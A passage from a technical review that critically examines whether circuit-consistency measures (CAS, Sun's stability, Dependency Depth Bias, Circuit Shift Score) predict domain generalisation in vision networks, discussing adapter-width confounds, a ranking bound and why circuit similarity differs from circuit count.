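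The correlations in the table are somewhat inflated because they come from the circuit size that worked best on each collection: 30 units per layer for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet. Finding the best size requires the accuracies that the score is supposed to predict. With 30 units, the Office-Home correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.78. For DomainNet, it is 0.65 with 20 units and 0.70 with 40. These are still higher than the correlations for validation accuracy, though only slightly on DomainNet.

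Banerjee and colleagues also measured sampling error, which Sun did not. When they extracted circuits repeatedly from different images in the same PACS domain, the average dissimilarity was 0.10, compared with 0.50 between domains, so sampling error does not explain most of the difference between domains. In a separate test, they generated images that changed gradually from paintings to photographs, and CAS fell steadily as the change increased.

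#### Higher consistency, lower accuracy

One of the paper's checks on its settings goes against the consistency version. The researchers varied the width of the adapters and averaged the results over the 48 networks:

| Parameters in an adapter | Average CAS on PACS | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 102,400 | 0.48 | 75.3% |
| 204,800 | 0.42 | 76.9% |
| 409,600 | 0.38 | 77.8% |
| 819,200 | 0.35 | 78.2% |
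| 1,638,400 | 0.31 | 78.5% |

Wider adapters gave less consistent circuits and better generalisation, and the same pattern appeared on Office-Home and DomainNet. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that narrow adapters cannot express differences between domains, which inflates their consistency score. They also suggest that wide adapters spread the shared circuit over redundant pathways, though they did not test for redundancy directly. If they are right, redundancy lowered the measured consistency without harming accuracy.

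Among networks with adapters of the same width, those with a higher CAS still tended to be more accurate. CAS can therefore help to choose between such networks, but it would rank networks with different adapter widths in the wrong order.

#### The ranking guarantee

Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking of networks becomes reliable as the number of domains grows. Take two networks whose scores differ by m on average, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference from one domain to another. If the researchers average over M randomly chosen domains, the probability of putting the two networks in the wrong order is at most

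σ² / (M · m²)

If σ equals m, the limit is one third with three domains and 5% with 20. The benchmarks have three to five training domains.

This result concerns how the networks rank by true CAS. To extend it to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume monotonicity, meaning that a network with higher accuracy over all domains always has a higher true CAS. They do not prove this assumption and say that it holds only approximately in their data. The guarantee for accuracy therefore depends on the relationship that the experiments are meant to establish.

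Their theoretical argument for the assumption covers only networks with perfect accuracy in every domain. They argue that such a network must use similar circuits for the same class across domains, except that it may compute the same function by different routes. The similarity measure would have to ignore these differences in route. This conflicts with their objection to activation measures such as CKA, which is that those measures cannot detect a change of route when the function stays the same.

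The argument also assumes that some images could belong to either of two domains. This is doubtful for photographs and sketches, and the researchers themselves measured almost no overlap between the two.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* gives a different kind of guarantee, an upper limit on the additional error a network makes on new combinations of familiar parts. Their index measures how consistently the network's intermediate representations respond when one part of the input changes. If the index on the training data is at least M₀, the additional error is at most a constant times 1 − M₀, plus a statistical term. A high index can therefore rule out a large failure, but a low index does not show that the network will fail.

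### Choosing a model and watching it in use

In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose two circuit measures for tracking how well vision transformers generalise to new, unlabelled data. Dependency Depth Bias helps to choose between models before use, and the Circuit Shift Score monitors a model once it is in use. They report that these measures tracked generalisation better than existing ones, by an average of 13.4% and 34.1% respectively.

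An online summary of *Inside-Out* describes Dependency Depth Bias as the logarithm of how much a model's circuit depends on deep layers relative to shallow ones. The idea is that deep layers represent more abstract features, which are more likely to persist when the style changes. The metric does not measure consistency, because a model could have one circuit or many and still get a high value.

Dependency Depth Bias also has a modest advantage over ordinary accuracy on PACS. Across all 12 combinations of a training domain and a different test domain in the supplement to *Inside-Out*, accuracy in the training domain had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy in the test domain, compared with 0.90 for the best version of Dependency Depth Bias. The linear fit improved more, with the average R² rising from 0.77 to 0.86.

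The models also started from different weights. Those that began with random weights averaged 20% accuracy in new PACS domains, while those that began with weights from OpenAI's CLIP, which was pretrained on images and captions, averaged 70%. Any measure that differs consistently between these groups will correlate with generalisation, even if it cannot rank models with the same pretraining by how well they generalise.

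The Circuit Shift Score is closer to the consistency version. It compares a model's circuit on familiar data with its circuit on new data, and a larger difference is supposed to predict a larger loss of accuracy. One variant uses the same rank correlation between edge scores as Sun's stability measure. Because the model stays the same, its size and training cannot explain why it does better on some data than on others.

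Banerjee and colleagues list a rank correlation of 0.98 for this score on PACS, higher than for their own score. But Peng and colleagues took their test data from only three domains and divided each at random into three parts to get nine test sets. A score that ordered the three domains correctly and the parts within each domain at random would have an expected rank correlation of 0.9, and a score unrelated to accuracy would order the three domains correctly one time in six. Peng and colleagues' other experiments used more varied data, including tissue slides from five hospitals and photographs with several kinds of blur and frost.

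A model's circuit may also change because the images have become harder to recognise. The change could then be a useful warning sign of errors even if it caused none of them. That would be enough for monitoring, but it would not show that consistent circuits make a model generalise.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues that circuit-based methods often struggle to give useful warnings of failure, and proposes measuring the whole system instead, much as doctors use biomarkers. De Varda and colleagues' comparison fits this view, since entropy, a simple measure of the output, did at least as well as the circuit. Banerjee and colleagues' comparison points the other way, because three common measures of activations did much worse than CAS.

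### Why sameness is not a low count

The hypothesis is often put as a preference for fewer circuits, but a high similarity score does not mean that a network has few. Imagine four networks that each handle two groups of inputs, such as photographs and sketches:

| Network | Circuits in use | Pathways per prediction | Similarity between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit handles every input | 1 | 1 | High |
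| Five parallel circuits all handle every input | 5 | 5 | High |
| Two circuits each handle half of both groups | 2 | 1 | High |
| Two circuits handle one group each | 2 | 1 | Low |

The first two networks are equally consistent, although one has five times as many pathways to each answer. The second network resembles the modular addition network, which used its five frequencies for every sum.

The last two networks have the same number of circuits but opposite similarity scores. Sun, Banerjee and Peng all average over many inputs before they compare circuits. If half the photographs and half the sketches use circuit A and the rest use circuit B, the average circuits for photographs and sketches will be the same mixture of A and B. The network then looks consistent even though it uses two circuits for one task. De Varda and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calculating their loading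 for each input, but it measures only how strongly an input engages one chosen circuit, not how many others are involved.

Sun connects stability with a low pathway count. Sun treats two circuits as different even if they carry out the same procedure, arguing that duplicate mechanisms lengthen a model's description and so loosen the bound on its error. But a network that sends photographs through one copy of a rule and sketches through another would have a stability near zero, even though the duplication would barely loosen the bound.

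Researchers could test each group's circuit on the other group's inputs, as Makou and colleagues did for words of different frequency, to find out whether a low similarity score reflects copies of the same rule or different rules. If the photograph circuit also recognises sketches, the network has a spare pathway and the low score is no reason to expect failure. If it doesn't, the network may have learned a separate rule for each style and might have no rule for a new style.
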